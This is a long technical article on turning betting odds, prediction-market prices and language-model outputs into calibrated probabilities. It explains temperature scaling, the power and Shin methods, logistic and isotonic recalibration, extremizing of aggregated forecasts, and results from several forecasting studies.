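Whelan objects to Shin's method mainly because it assumes that bookmakers make no profit. Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, kept 10.7% of the money bet with it in the UK and Ireland in 2022 and 11.8% in 2023. If a bookmaker makes a profit, the formula wrongly counts the margin as protection against insiders. For a match between two equal teams with prices that sum to 1.05, it estimates that insiders place 5% of the money, even if there are none. This is a strong reason not to use z as a measure of insider betting, but a weaker reason to reject the probabilities, because a formula based on a wrong explanation can still give roughly accurate probabilities.

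### Why temperature scaling is the power method

Temperature scaling divides every token's score by a number T, the temperature, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To see what that does to the probabilities, let S be the sum of the exponentials of the original scores. Each original probability is p_i = exp(score_i)/S, so exp(score_i) = S × p_i. Dividing the score by T raises both sides to the power 1/T:

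exp(score_i/T) = S^(1/T) × p_i^(1/T)

The factor S^(1/T) is the same for every token, so it cancels when we divide by the new total:

new p_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + …)

Temperature scaling therefore raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. The power method does the same with k = 1/T, but its results already add up to one and need no rescaling. Temperature scaling gives the same result whether we start from the inverse odds or the multiplicative probabilities, because rescaling cancels the factor of 1.05. In the football example, the power method is temperature scaling with a T of about 0.95.

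*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) uses this equivalence to show that anyone who has the probabilities can apply temperature scaling without the scores. It traces the method to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated.

With two outcomes, temperature scaling multiplies the log odds by 1/T, so it is recalibration with a slope of 1/T and an intercept of zero. A temperature of 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 (90%) into 3 to 1 (75%). With more outcomes, the neutral point is an equal share for each outcome instead of 50%. If four options have 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading option to 57%. Treating that option as a yes-or-no forecast and applying the matching slope of 2 would lower it to 31%.

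The equivalence holds for a single token or a list of complete answers, but not for text that a model writes one token at a time. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are just "No", and the other 90% start with "It" and continue in one of a thousand equally likely ways. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the power one-half, then normalizing, reduces "No" to about 1%. Setting the temperature to 2 at each token changes the odds of starting with "It" from 9:1 to 3:1, which raises "No" to 25%. This makes the most likely answer even more likely, although people usually raise the temperature to get more varied text. Mattei and Loureiro also warn that a higher temperature does not necessarily make a language model's output more uncertain.

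### Where the exponent comes from

The power method can't correct a model's probabilities because they already add up to one. The only exponent that keeps their sum at one is 1, which changes nothing. Developers instead collect questions with known answers and choose the temperature that gives the best average log score. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is a single best temperature as long as the model gets at least one question wrong and its probabilities aren't all tied. If it gets every question right, the best temperature is zero, which gives its top answer to each question a probability of one. A model could easily get every question right by luck if there are only 20 easy ones. Developers can guard against this by forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction never increases confidence.

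Exchange prices have the same limitation when they come from midpoints. The midpoints for Yes and No add up to one, so the slope of 1.83 that Le estimated for political contracts could not be estimated from them. The ask prices of 74 and 29 cents give an exponent of about 1.05, but a wider spread would increase it even if the bias stayed the same.

A bookmaker's overround depends on costs and competition as well as on any bias, so the exponent that removes the overround may overcorrect or undercorrect the bias. The only way to check is to compare the resulting probabilities with past results.

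### Ninety thousand football matches

In *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) tested the conversions on 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons, using odds from five bookmakers. They also proposed an equal-confidence method, which subtracts an amount proportional to √(1 − r_i) from each inverse odds r_i. For the match above, it gives .587, .283 and .131. The table shows the average log scores (lower is better).

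| Bookmaker | Multiplicative | Shin | Power | Equal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 |

Dividing by the sum did worst at all five bookmakers. The power method did best at Bet365 and William Hill, and the equal-confidence method did best at the other three. But the differences are tiny. Giving each result a one-third chance would score 1.0986. The odds improve on that by about .095, while the choice of method changes the score by at most .0013, which raises the typical probability assigned to the actual result by only about .05 percentage points. The choice should matter more for extreme longshots, which are less common in football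 than in horse racing.

Goto and colleagues also tested the assumptions behind the methods. They reason that in Shin's model a smaller overround means fewer insiders, which should make the odds less accurate. Across roughly 60 combinations of bookmaker and season, they found no significant relationship between the overround and the log score. With so few combinations, the test could easily miss a modest relationship, so Whelan's argument about profits is the better reason to doubt the model.

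The power method raises the inverse odds to a power β and divides each by the total of these powers. Researchers tested it by choosing the β that made past results most likely. This is temperature scaling with T = 1/β, fitted by minimizing the log score. The fitted exponents ranged from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten, equivalent to temperatures of 0.94 and 0.87. Language models usually need temperatures above 1 because they are too confident, while the bookmakers' prices needed temperatures below 1 because they were not extreme enough.

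Before the final division, the fitted probabilities added up to between .95 and .98 on average. They would have added up to one if the exponent derived from the overround were right, so fitting the exponent to past results gives a stronger correction than the power method. With William Hill's exponent of 1.12, the probabilities in the example become .598, .275 and .127.

It's harder to tell how much the fitting improves the forecasts. The fitted model scored 1.00239 at William Hill, better than any method in the table, but 1.00375 at Bet365, worse than all of them. Dividing by the sum is the special case with an exponent of 1, so the fitted model could not have scored worse than that method on the matches used to fit it. The fitted model's scores and those in the table therefore probably come from different matches and can't be compared directly.

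A single exponent can fit draws poorly. A draw is usually a longshot, so Shin's method and the power method lower its probability. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) shows Shin's method doing this in ten seasons of Spanish football. But in Goto and colleagues' data, these methods predicted too few draws, while dividing by the sum predicted about the right number. The fitted model also predicted significantly too few draws at four of the five bookmakers. Goto and colleagues suggest that the bias is weaker for draws and that draws need their own exponent.

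### Normalizing over a model's answer options

Dividing by the sum is also useful for language models, where the total is usually less than 1. Suppose that after a multiple-choice question, a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of .42, .18, .06 and .04. The remaining .30 belongs to other text, such as the first word of a full sentence. Dividing each probability by their sum, .70, gives 60%, 26%, 9% and 6%. Developers often do this with the few most likely tokens that a company reveals; *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the top 20.

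*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that the total probability given to the letters depended more on whether the model had understood the task than on its doubt about the answer. The paper had started from the idea that the missing .30 might be a useful sign of doubt. Leaving out all tokens other than the letters improved calibration significantly.

Normalizing preserves the order of the options within a question but can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose the top option has .40 out of a total of .50 in one question and .60 out of .90 in another. Normalizing raises these to 80% and 67%, so the first question now ranks above the second. Because the ranking can change, AUROC can rise or fall. The ratios between options within a question stay the same, so any bias that favors one option over another remains.

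When the options are words instead of letters, the probabilities of each answer's different wordings should be added before normalizing. Suppose a model predicts the winner of a match and gives "Spain" .30, "United States" .20, "USA" .15 and "US" .05. Normalizing over only the listed names, "Spain" and "United States", makes Spain the favorite at 60%, but adding the probabilities of the three names for the United States first makes the United States the favorite at 57%.

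Summing the probabilities of every wording of an answer is rarely possible, because nobody can list them all. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) therefore samples answers and counts those with the same meaning, but warns that the resulting shares may still be miscalibrated. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* instead tried to make models use the listed wording by putting the options and two worked examples in the prompt. For models trained to follow instructions, competition between wordings could then have changed the top answer in at most 5% of cases. For some models trained only to predict text, listing the options reduced accuracy.

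It is possible to know which answer is most probable without knowing its exact probability. If the top two options are at 60% and 30%, the first stays ahead wherever the remaining 10% belongs, but its full probability could be anything from 60% to 70%.

Language models' stated probabilities can also have an overround. Michael and colleagues asked models for a probability for every option and divided by the sum when the numbers didn't add up to one. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which models' confidences in several candidate answers often added up to more than one and were still too high. The power method would be a poor choice here because an excess always gives it an exponent above 1, which strengthens the leading answer relative to the rest, while an overconfident model needs an exponent below 1. Dividing by the sum leaves the ratios between answers unchanged, and a temperature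 fitted to known answers can then correct the remaining overconfidence.

### Temperature scaling of post-trained models

A single temperature can greatly improve calibration. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six post-trained open models whether each of nearly 1,400 items from seven safety tests should be flagged as harmful. Hu normalized the probabilities over the two options and fitted one temperature per model on half of the items. On the other half, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. It did not change the models' decisions or the order of their confidences.

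One of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, needed a different correction. It flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. A higher temperature would move its probabilities of harm toward 50% but never past it, so the model would still flag the same harmless items, with less confidence. Lowering the intercept would make it flag fewer of them.

A temperature also depends on the questions used to fit it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions, with temperatures fitted either to similar questions or to general instructions. The table shows the ECE.

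| Model | No correction | Fitted to similar questions | Fitted to general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | .178 | .022 | .251 |
| Vicuna 7B | .058 | .029 | .095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | .112 | .059 | .061 |
| Mistral 7B | .335 | .056 | .274 |

The temperature fitted to similar questions helped every model. The temperature fitted to general instructions made two of the four models worse, although it worked almost as well for OLMo.

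Newer models show the same dependence. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), temperature scaling raised the benchmark score of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model by 6.7 points and that of the 12-billion-parameter version by 10 points. Further training on similar decisions brought the best temperatures much closer to 1 and reduced the gain from scaling. For some of the trained Qwen models, the best temperature on the fitting questions was below 1. Because such temperatures didn't always carry over to the benchmark, the researchers replaced them with 1, the safeguard that Mattei and Loureiro describe.

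Developers can also apply a temperature to stated confidence by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) did this for a model trained with rewards for correct answers, and found a best temperature of about 48 on medical questions. At that temperature, a stated 90% becomes 51% and a stated 99% becomes 52%. A temperature this high suggests that the stated numbers carried little usable information about which answers were right. The method is also limited because no temperature can turn a number above 50% into one below it. For example, ChatGPT rated a set of mathematical conjectures at 62% on average and settled them 10% of the time, but that 62% would stay above 50% at any temperature.

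Temperature scaling can improve the ranking of answers if developers apply it to each token before sampling. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that one fitted temperature improved both the calibration and the discrimination of semantic confidence. Temperature preserves the order of token probabilities at each step, but the share of answers with each meaning depends on many steps, so the order of those shares can change.

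### Fitting a temperature without known answers

Base models, which have not been post-trained, are often well calibrated, so they can partly replace known answers in choosing a temperature. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose the temperature that brings a post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to a base model's. This determines the strength of the correction without using any outcomes, as the overround does for odds.

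The method uses only questions on which the base and post-trained models give the same answer. When the models disagree, the base model's confidence refers to a different answer. The base model may give the post-trained model's answer a probability of only 10%, even if such answers are usually right, and matching these low probabilities would make the temperature far too high.

On a broad test of academic subjects, this method lowered the ECE of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. Fitting the temperature to known answers lowered it slightly less, to 9.7%, probably because there were few such answers for each subject. The base model can come from another company. Using the base version of Gemma 3 12B reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

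The substitute may not work for models that reason before answering. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they studied. They instead had each model answer every question twice and recorded whether the answers agreed. A single pair is weak evidence about one question, but the method pools pairs with similar token scores. If answers with a token score near .8 agree with a second attempt 65% of the time, the method assigns them 65% confidence. This substantially improved calibration across nine models and five sets of questions. The method assumes that answers agree about as often as they are correct, so it will assign too much confidence when a model keeps making the same mistake.

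## Recalibrating against past outcomes

Temperature scaling can only make forecasts more or less extreme. Someone with a record of past forecasts and their outcomes can also learn whether the forecasts run too high or too low, and whether the error depends on how high the forecast is. Researchers use the same few methods to correct market prices and language model outputs. The methods differ mainly in how flexible the correction is, and a more flexible correction requires more past outcomes.

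### Logistic recalibration

Logistic recalibration fits the straight line introduced earlier, in which the log odds of the true frequency are a + b × the log odds of the quoted number. The fitted a and b are the values that give the past outcomes the best average log score. Suppose 20 out of 100 contracts priced at 30 cents paid out, and 76 out of 100 priced at 70 cents. In log odds, the prices are −0.85 and 0.85, and the payout rates are −1.39 and 1.15. The line through these two points has a slope of 1.50 and an intercept of −0.12, and it converts a new price of 80 cents to 88%.

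The method needs relatively little data because two numbers describe the curve, but 200 contracts are still few. The standard error of the slope in this example is about 0.2, so the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.9, and the intercept could well be zero. Halving these errors takes four times as many contracts. Le required at least 200 trades for each estimate and added a small penalty on large coefficients, which makes the estimates more stable where data are scarce.

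### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the payout rate never falls as the price rises, so the fit need not be a straight line. The algorithm sorts the contracts by price and finds the payout rate at each price. Wherever a price has a lower payout rate than the price just below it, the algorithm pools the two and assigns both their combined rate. It repeats this until no such drops remain. The table shows an example with ten contracts at each price.

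| Price | Contracts that paid out | Raw rate | Isotonic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 65 cents | 8 of 10 | 80% | 70% |
| 70 cents | 6 of 10 | 60% | 70% |
| 75 cents | 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% |

Unlike a straight line in log odds, the resulting curve can fit a bias that is strong at mid-range prices and fades near the extremes, as the favorite–longshot bias on Polymarket seems to do.

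This method needs much more data, because each step of the curve depends only on nearby outcomes. Estimating a payout rate of about 75% with a standard error of 3 points takes roughly 200 independent contracts near a single price. The method can also erase real differences, like the one between 65 and 70 cents in the table. If none of the 30 lowest-priced contracts paid out, it would assign all such events a probability of zero.

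### A political price corrected both ways

Le gives an intercept as well as a slope for each of the 216 combinations of subject, time left and trade size on Kalshi. To correct a price, a reader finds the matching intercept and slope, applies the formula and converts the result back to a probability. The earlier figure of 83% for a political contract at 70 cents left out the intercept.

The political intercepts average almost zero (−0.006), but individual ones are typically about 0.2 above or below that. With a slope of 1.83, a price of 70 cents becomes 79% if the intercept is −0.2 and 85% if it is +0.2. The largest political intercept was 0.495 in absolute value, which would give 74% or 89% depending on its sign. When only the average intercept is known, the 83% that comes from setting it to zero is therefore the middle of a fairly wide range.

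The check on Le's slopes mentioned earlier used isotonic regression. For political contracts priced at 75 cents, it estimates a probability of 88.6%, and the line with a slope of 1.83 gives 88.2%. The match is partly luck, because the isotonic estimate pools political trades from every period, while the slope of 1.83 describes only those made between two days and a month before closing. For weather contracts at the same price, the isotonic estimate is 69.1%, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.73 if the intercept is zero.

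Le then asked how well subject, time left and trade size predict the 216 slopes. A model with 72 parameters explained 87.3% of the variance among the slopes used to fit it. When Le left out one slope at a time and predicted it from the others, the share fell to 71.5%. A model this flexible would explain about 33% of the variance even in randomly shuffled slopes, so the pattern is real, though 87.3% overstates its strength.

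The 71.5% measures how well the model fills gaps in a table, which is easier than forecasting. The same election can contribute trades to several neighboring combinations, so the slope left out isn't independent of the slopes used to predict it. When Le left out a whole subject or a whole range of trade sizes, the predictions were poor, so the model isn't a reliable way to estimate the slope for a kind of contract it has never covered. The test also doesn't show how well this year's slopes will fit next year's contracts.

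### Why averages fall too close to 50%

Many forecasts combine the opinions of several people or several runs of a language model, usually by averaging. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why such averages tend to be too cautious even when the individual forecasters aren't.

One reason an average of forecasts can be too close to 50% is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the best available forecast is 90%, and two people miss it by 1.5 in log odds, in opposite directions. One says 97.6% and the other says 66.8%. Their average is only 82%, because the high forecast can't exceed 100% while the low one has more room to fall. Averaging the log odds instead would give 90%. With many forecasters, the median would also be close to 90%, since equal numbers err on each side.

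The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds and five people each hold a separate piece of evidence that multiplies its odds by 1.5. Each of them correctly says 60%, so the mean and the median are both 60%. Someone who had all five pieces would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and say 88%. Getting from 60% to 88% requires a slope of 5. If all five people had the same piece of evidence, 60% would be right and the slope would be 1. How far to move an average therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone.

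Baron and colleagues tested this on 1,973 people who forecast international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They grouped the forecasters by self-rated expertise on each of about 80 questions with two possible answers, then found the slope that gave each group the best Brier score.

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best slope | Brier score before | Brier score after |
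|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | .187 | .148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | .176 | .160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | .196 | .139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | .184 | .153 |

The median needed a smaller correction than the mean, as expected if the ends of the scale cause part of the problem. The experts' forecasts needed a smaller correction than the others', presumably because each expert was missing less information. After correction, the less expert group's average scored better than the experts' average.

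These slopes are less certain than they look. When the researchers left out one question, the slope of 2.43 typically changed by about 0.05. The standard formula for this test multiplies that change by roughly the square root of the number of questions, so the standard error is closer to 0.45. The researchers also calculated the improved scores on the same questions they used to fit the slopes, which somewhat overstates the improvement.

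### Extremizing

Extremizing moves a probability away from 50% by multiplying its log odds by a number d above 1, as a temperature of 1/d does. A common version combines n forecasts and extremizes them in one step:

log odds of the result = (d/n) × [log(p_1/(1−p_1)) + … + log(p_n/(1−p_n))]

Alur and colleagues prove that this is a special case of logistic recalibration. Let G be the geometric mean of the forecasts, which is the nth root of their product, and let H be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the event won't happen. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the sum in brackets divided by n is log(G/H). Rescaling G and H to add up to one gives the probability g = G/(G+H), whose odds are G/H. The formula then becomes:

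log odds of the result = 0 + d × log odds of g

Extremizing is therefore logistic recalibration of the rescaled geometric mean, with a slope of d and no intercept. For example, forecasts of 60%, 80% and 90% correspond to odds of 1.5, 4 and 9, which have a geometric mean of 3.78, or a probability of 79%. Raising these mean odds to the power d, with d at 1.73, gives odds of about 10, or a probability of 91%.

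Leaving out the intercept means treating 50% as the neutral point. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for moving forecasts away from the base rate (how often events of that kind happen) instead. Suppose the base rate is 10% and the forecasts average 20%. The forecasters have evidence that makes the event more likely than usual, and pooling their evidence should probably raise the figure further. Multiplying the average's log odds by 1.73 lowers it to 8%. Multiplying the difference in log odds between the average and the base rate by 1.73 raises it to 31%. The second calculation is the same as the first with an intercept of 1.6 added.

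Sometimes the best correction is to make the average less extreme. The Bayesian method in the same paper did this in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset, and much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for a model of forecasters with partly overlapping information, that making the average slightly more extreme is more likely to help than to hurt, but this doesn't guarantee an improvement on any particular question.

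The size of d is also disputed. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, objects that it gives the analyst an extra number to adjust. Alur and colleagues avoid fitting d by using √3, or about 1.73, which they take from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021). However, the proof in that paper covers a different operation, which moves the ordinary average of many experts' estimates away from a known prior by a factor that approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. With a prior of 10% and an average of 20%, this rule gives about 27%, while multiplying the log odds by √3 gives about 8%. Neyman and Roughgarden provide a good argument for extremizing when the prior is known, but using √3 as a slope in log odds has to be justified by how well it works in practice.

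### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, tested that slope in a complete forecasting system. Ten agents, each normally a separate run of OpenAI's o3 model, research a question independently. Each agent searches the news, choosing each new search based on what it has already found, and then states a probability.

A supervisor, also a language model, reads the agents' reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. It then proposes a revised forecast and rates its confidence in the revision. If the confidence is high, the system uses the revised forecast. Otherwise, it uses the average of the ten agents' forecasts. Finally, the system multiplies the log odds of the forecast by √3.

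The researchers tested the system on ForecastBench, a collection of questions from prediction markets and public data series, and on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology. The table compares the system's Brier scores with those of other forecasters, including superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. The second column covers the 76 ForecastBench questions that come from markets.

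| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 498 questions | Market questions in ForecastBench, 76 | Heavily traded markets, 1,610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | .1076 | .0753 | .1258 |
| Superforecasters | .1110 | .0740 | |
| Public survey | .1451 | .1035 | |
| OpenAI o3 | .1221 | .1096 | .1324 |
| Market price | | .0965 | .1106 |

The differences between the system and the superforecasters are small enough to be due to chance. The human figure is the median of about eight people per question. All these events had already happened, so the system's searches could have revealed the answers. The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed them. In a pessimistic check, they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question with at least five suspect results, and the score worsened by only .0007.

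The final correction, multiplying the log odds of the average forecast by √3, contributed a large part of the result. On the 498 questions, it improved the score by .0064, compared with .0090 from searching the news and .0042 from averaging ten forecasts instead of using one. Without it, the version with the supervisor scored .1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. The same correction can improve human forecasts, and the best slope for the superforecasters was 1.72. The system still scored better than their corrected forecasts. Its own best slope would have been 2.27.

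The researchers also compared several corrections on these questions. They fixed the slope at √3, fitted the correction to the other questions in ForecastBench, or fitted it to an older benchmark.

| Correction | Slope fixed at √3 | Fitted to ForecastBench | Fitted to the older benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic recalibration of the mean | .1076 | .1071 | .1104 |
| Extremizing the geometric mean | .1085 | | |
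| Isotonic regression | | .1097 | .1134 |
| Linear regression | | .1119 | .1125 |

With no correction, the score was .1140. When fitted to the older benchmark, logistic recalibration kept about half of its gain, while isotonic regression kept only about a seventh. Isotonic regression is more flexible, and it seems to have fitted details that didn't carry over. The fixed slope did better than any correction learned from the older benchmark, which is a good reason to prefer a simple correction when the new questions may differ from the old ones.

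### Combining a model's forecast with a price

On the heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the AIA Forecaster, but a mix of the two was better than either. The best mix gave the price a weight of 0.67 and the system 0.33, and its Brier score was .106. To see how a worse forecaster can improve a better one, let w be the weight on the price:

Brier score of the mix = w × price's score + (1−w) × model's score − w(1−w) × average squared gap between the two forecasts

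The first two terms add up to .1156, which is worse than the price alone. If the forecasts typically differ by about 21 percentage points, subtracting the third term brings the total down to .106. A second forecaster is therefore useful if it is reasonably accurate and disagrees with the price often enough. One that copied the price would add nothing, because the two forecasts would never differ.

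On the 76 market questions in ForecastBench, the best weights were almost the reverse, with 0.87 on the system. On questions left out of the fitting, the mix scored .079, worse than the .075 of the system alone. With so few questions, the plausible weights on the system ran from 0.42 to 1, so this result is weak evidence about whether including the price improves the forecast.

*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gain on 856 Kalshi contracts about whether a company would say a certain word on its next earnings call. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the price from a week before the call and told it to revise that price based on news and the previous call's transcript. The price scored .1402, and the model's revision was worse at .1470. A mix of the two, with a weight of 0.7 on the price, was slightly better than the price alone at .1392.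 The contracts came from only 70 calls, so a gain of .001 could easily be luck.

The model's revisions were better calibrated than the price, with an expected calibration error of .051 compared with .065. But the revisions had a worse Brier score because they were less good at separating the words that companies said from the words they didn't. Kim and colleagues also listed the price among the other information without telling the model to start from it. The Brier score was then .1674, which was worse than the score for the price alone.

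Mixing the market price and the model's probability always gives a result between the two, a weakness shared with averaging people's forecasts. If a price of 70 cents and a model's 70% rest on different evidence, the right answer is probably above 70%. A fitted formula with an intercept and separate slopes for the price and the model can give a probability above or below both, but it requires estimating three numbers instead of one.

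### Newer forecasting systems

Recalibration doesn't always help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence after every search. In a test on 400 ForecastBench questions, logistic recalibration produced no detectable improvement. The test favored recalibration because the data used for fitting could include forecasts for other dates on the same question. Preliminary trials with another model, Kimi K2.5, had shown small gains.

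Part of the explanation may be that errors in different subjects cancel out. Murphy reports that the system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a data service. To allow for this, Murphy also tried a version with one slope for all questions and a separate intercept for each source, but it didn't detectably help either. Correcting overconfidence in one source and underconfidence in another requires different slopes, which this version didn't have. The DBnomics forecasts also came from a simple statistical program instead of the language model, so there was little reason to expect them to need the same correction.

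Murphy's system received the market price for every question that had one. Across all questions, it significantly outperformed a baseline that used the price for market questions and historical base rates for the rest. On the 200 market questions alone, its lead over the price was not statistically significant.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen et al., 2026) reports that the best AI systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters. It also finds that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so adding forecasts from similar models contributes little. The most useful additions came from models such as Grok 4, whose forecasts were less like the others. The case for extremizing with a large slope depends on forecasters having separate information, so ten agents that run on one model and find the same articles may need a much smaller correction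 than ten people who know different things.

### Where learned corrections fail

A single correction that always rises with the quoted number can't change the order of the forecasts, so it can't add missing information. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), four Claude models had Brier scores of about .19 on prediction-market questions, only .024 to .033 better than always forecasting the base rate. Such a correction might improve those scores if the models' probabilities don't match how often events happen, but it can't make the models better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Separate corrections for each subject can add a little information by reordering forecasts. By Le's estimates, a political contract at 70 cents is more likely to pay out than a weather contract at 75.

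A correction for one subject is also easy to misapply to another. Applying the political slope of 1.83 to a weather contract priced at 75 cents would give 88%, but such contracts pay out about 69% of the time. The correction would increase the error from 6 points to 19.

A record of related events contains less information than its length suggests. The 1,610 questions in the AIA Forecaster's market test come from 322 markets, with five forecast dates each, and some of those markets probably depended on the same news. The problem is far worse with individual trades. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the 50-fold increase in Le's standard errors means that a million trades carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. Anyone testing a correction should keep all forecasts about one event in the same set, either the fitting data or the test data.

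Past outcomes provide little data for recalibrating forecasts near 0% or 100%, because surprises there are rare. Among 1,000 independent forecasts of 0.1%, one event should happen on average, and seeing none or two would be very weak evidence about the true rate. Le's fitted lines don't cover prices below 5 cents or above 95. Extending the line for political markets to 2 cents would give 0.08%, a 25-fold reduction unsupported by data. The Brier score is a poor check on such mistakes, because raising the forecast for an event that happens from 99.5% to 99.9% changes the score by only 0.000024. Even the log score can't expose them if the record contains no confident forecasts that turned out wrong.

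Corrections to market prices can also stop working once they are published, because traders can act on them. If a political contract priced at 70 cents has an 83% chance of paying out, a buyer can expect to earn 13 cents, or about 19%, before fees. If enough traders bought, the price would rise to 83 cents, and anyone still applying the old correction would read it as a 95% chance. This could be one reason why the bias on Kalshi seemed weaker in early 2025, though that estimate is imprecise. Corrections may stay accurate for longer in small markets and in contracts that lock up money for months, because traders have less to gain from acting on them.

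## Correcting the cause and changing the incentive

Recalibration uses past outcomes to estimate a distortion, whatever its cause. Someone who knows the cause may be able to reverse the distortion directly, or measure it on a question whose answer is already known. Exchanges and developers can also change the rewards that produce prices and model outputs.

### One formula for investors and reward training

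Investors' need for money and a developer's rewards change probabilities in the same way:

risk-neutral probability of an outcome = physical probability × value of a dollar / sum over all outcomes

trained probability of an answer = base probability × exp(reward/β) / sum over all answers

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the second formula gives the single best solution when training combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula's form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. The comparison with asset prices rests on the similar form of the equations, so it shows which corrections could work in both settings but doesn't show that investors and training algorithms behave alike.

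In both formulas, a multiplier shifts the log odds by an amount that depends on the case. Let p be the original probability of an outcome and m its multiplier, so the distorted probability is proportional to p × m. A single slope b restores the original in every case only if:

p = constant × (p × m)^b

m = another constant × p^(1/b − 1)

Solving the first line for m gives the second. So one slope is enough only when the multiplier is a power of the probability.

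The value of money rarely meets this condition. Suppose a stock market crash has a 10% chance, an ordinary year 80% and a boom 10%, and a dollar is worth 2, 1 and 0.5 in these outcomes. The risk-neutral probabilities are then 19%, 76% and 5%. The crash and the boom are equally likely, but raising 19% and 5% to a common power can't make them equal again. Dividing each risk-neutral probability by the value of a dollar in that outcome, then rescaling so that they sum to 100%, recovers the original probabilities.

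A reward for correct answers comes closer to meeting the condition, because it gives larger multipliers to more likely answers. This may be why a single temperature corrects many post-trained models fairly well. A reward for optimism doesn't meet the condition, so correcting its effect still requires an intercept.

Reversing the reward formula exactly requires the reward and β, which companies seldom publish. Some developers also leave out the penalty, which makes β zero, so the formula can't be reversed. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they trained a model to state its confidence.

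With an open model, anyone can often run the base model and read its probabilities, so there is no need to reverse the effects of later training. The equivalent for a market would be a second market in which the same traders held the same beliefs but didn't care about risk, and no such market exists. Surveys and forecasting contests ask for beliefs without putting money at stake, but the people who answer them aren't the traders.

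This difference affects how precisely we can measure the distortion. Dividing a trained model's odds by its base model's gives the exact effect of training on an answer. Estimates of what a dollar is worth after a stock market crash can't be as exact, because crashes are too rare for us to know their physical probability precisely. However, the base model is a poor reference for models that reason at length.

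### Asking a model an empty question

A chemist can find out how much of a reading comes from the instrument by testing a sample without the substance being measured. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. The prompts contained a few labeled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new review to label. Reordering four examples could change the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model tested from 54% to 93%.

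The researchers found that the model favored labels that appeared often in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that were common in the training text. To measure the combined effect, they replaced the new review with "N/A". Positive and negative should then have been equally likely, but in one prompt "positive" got 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the blank and rescales. A review that the model rates 70% positive becomes:

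(0.70/0.618) / (0.70/0.618 + 0.30/0.382) = 59%

The method subtracts 0.48 from the log odds of every rating, which is an intercept of −0.48 with a slope of 1. It raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues compare it to zeroing a scale and distinguish it from matching confidence to accuracy. A model corrected this way can still be overconfident, just as a zeroed scale can still show two kilograms as three.

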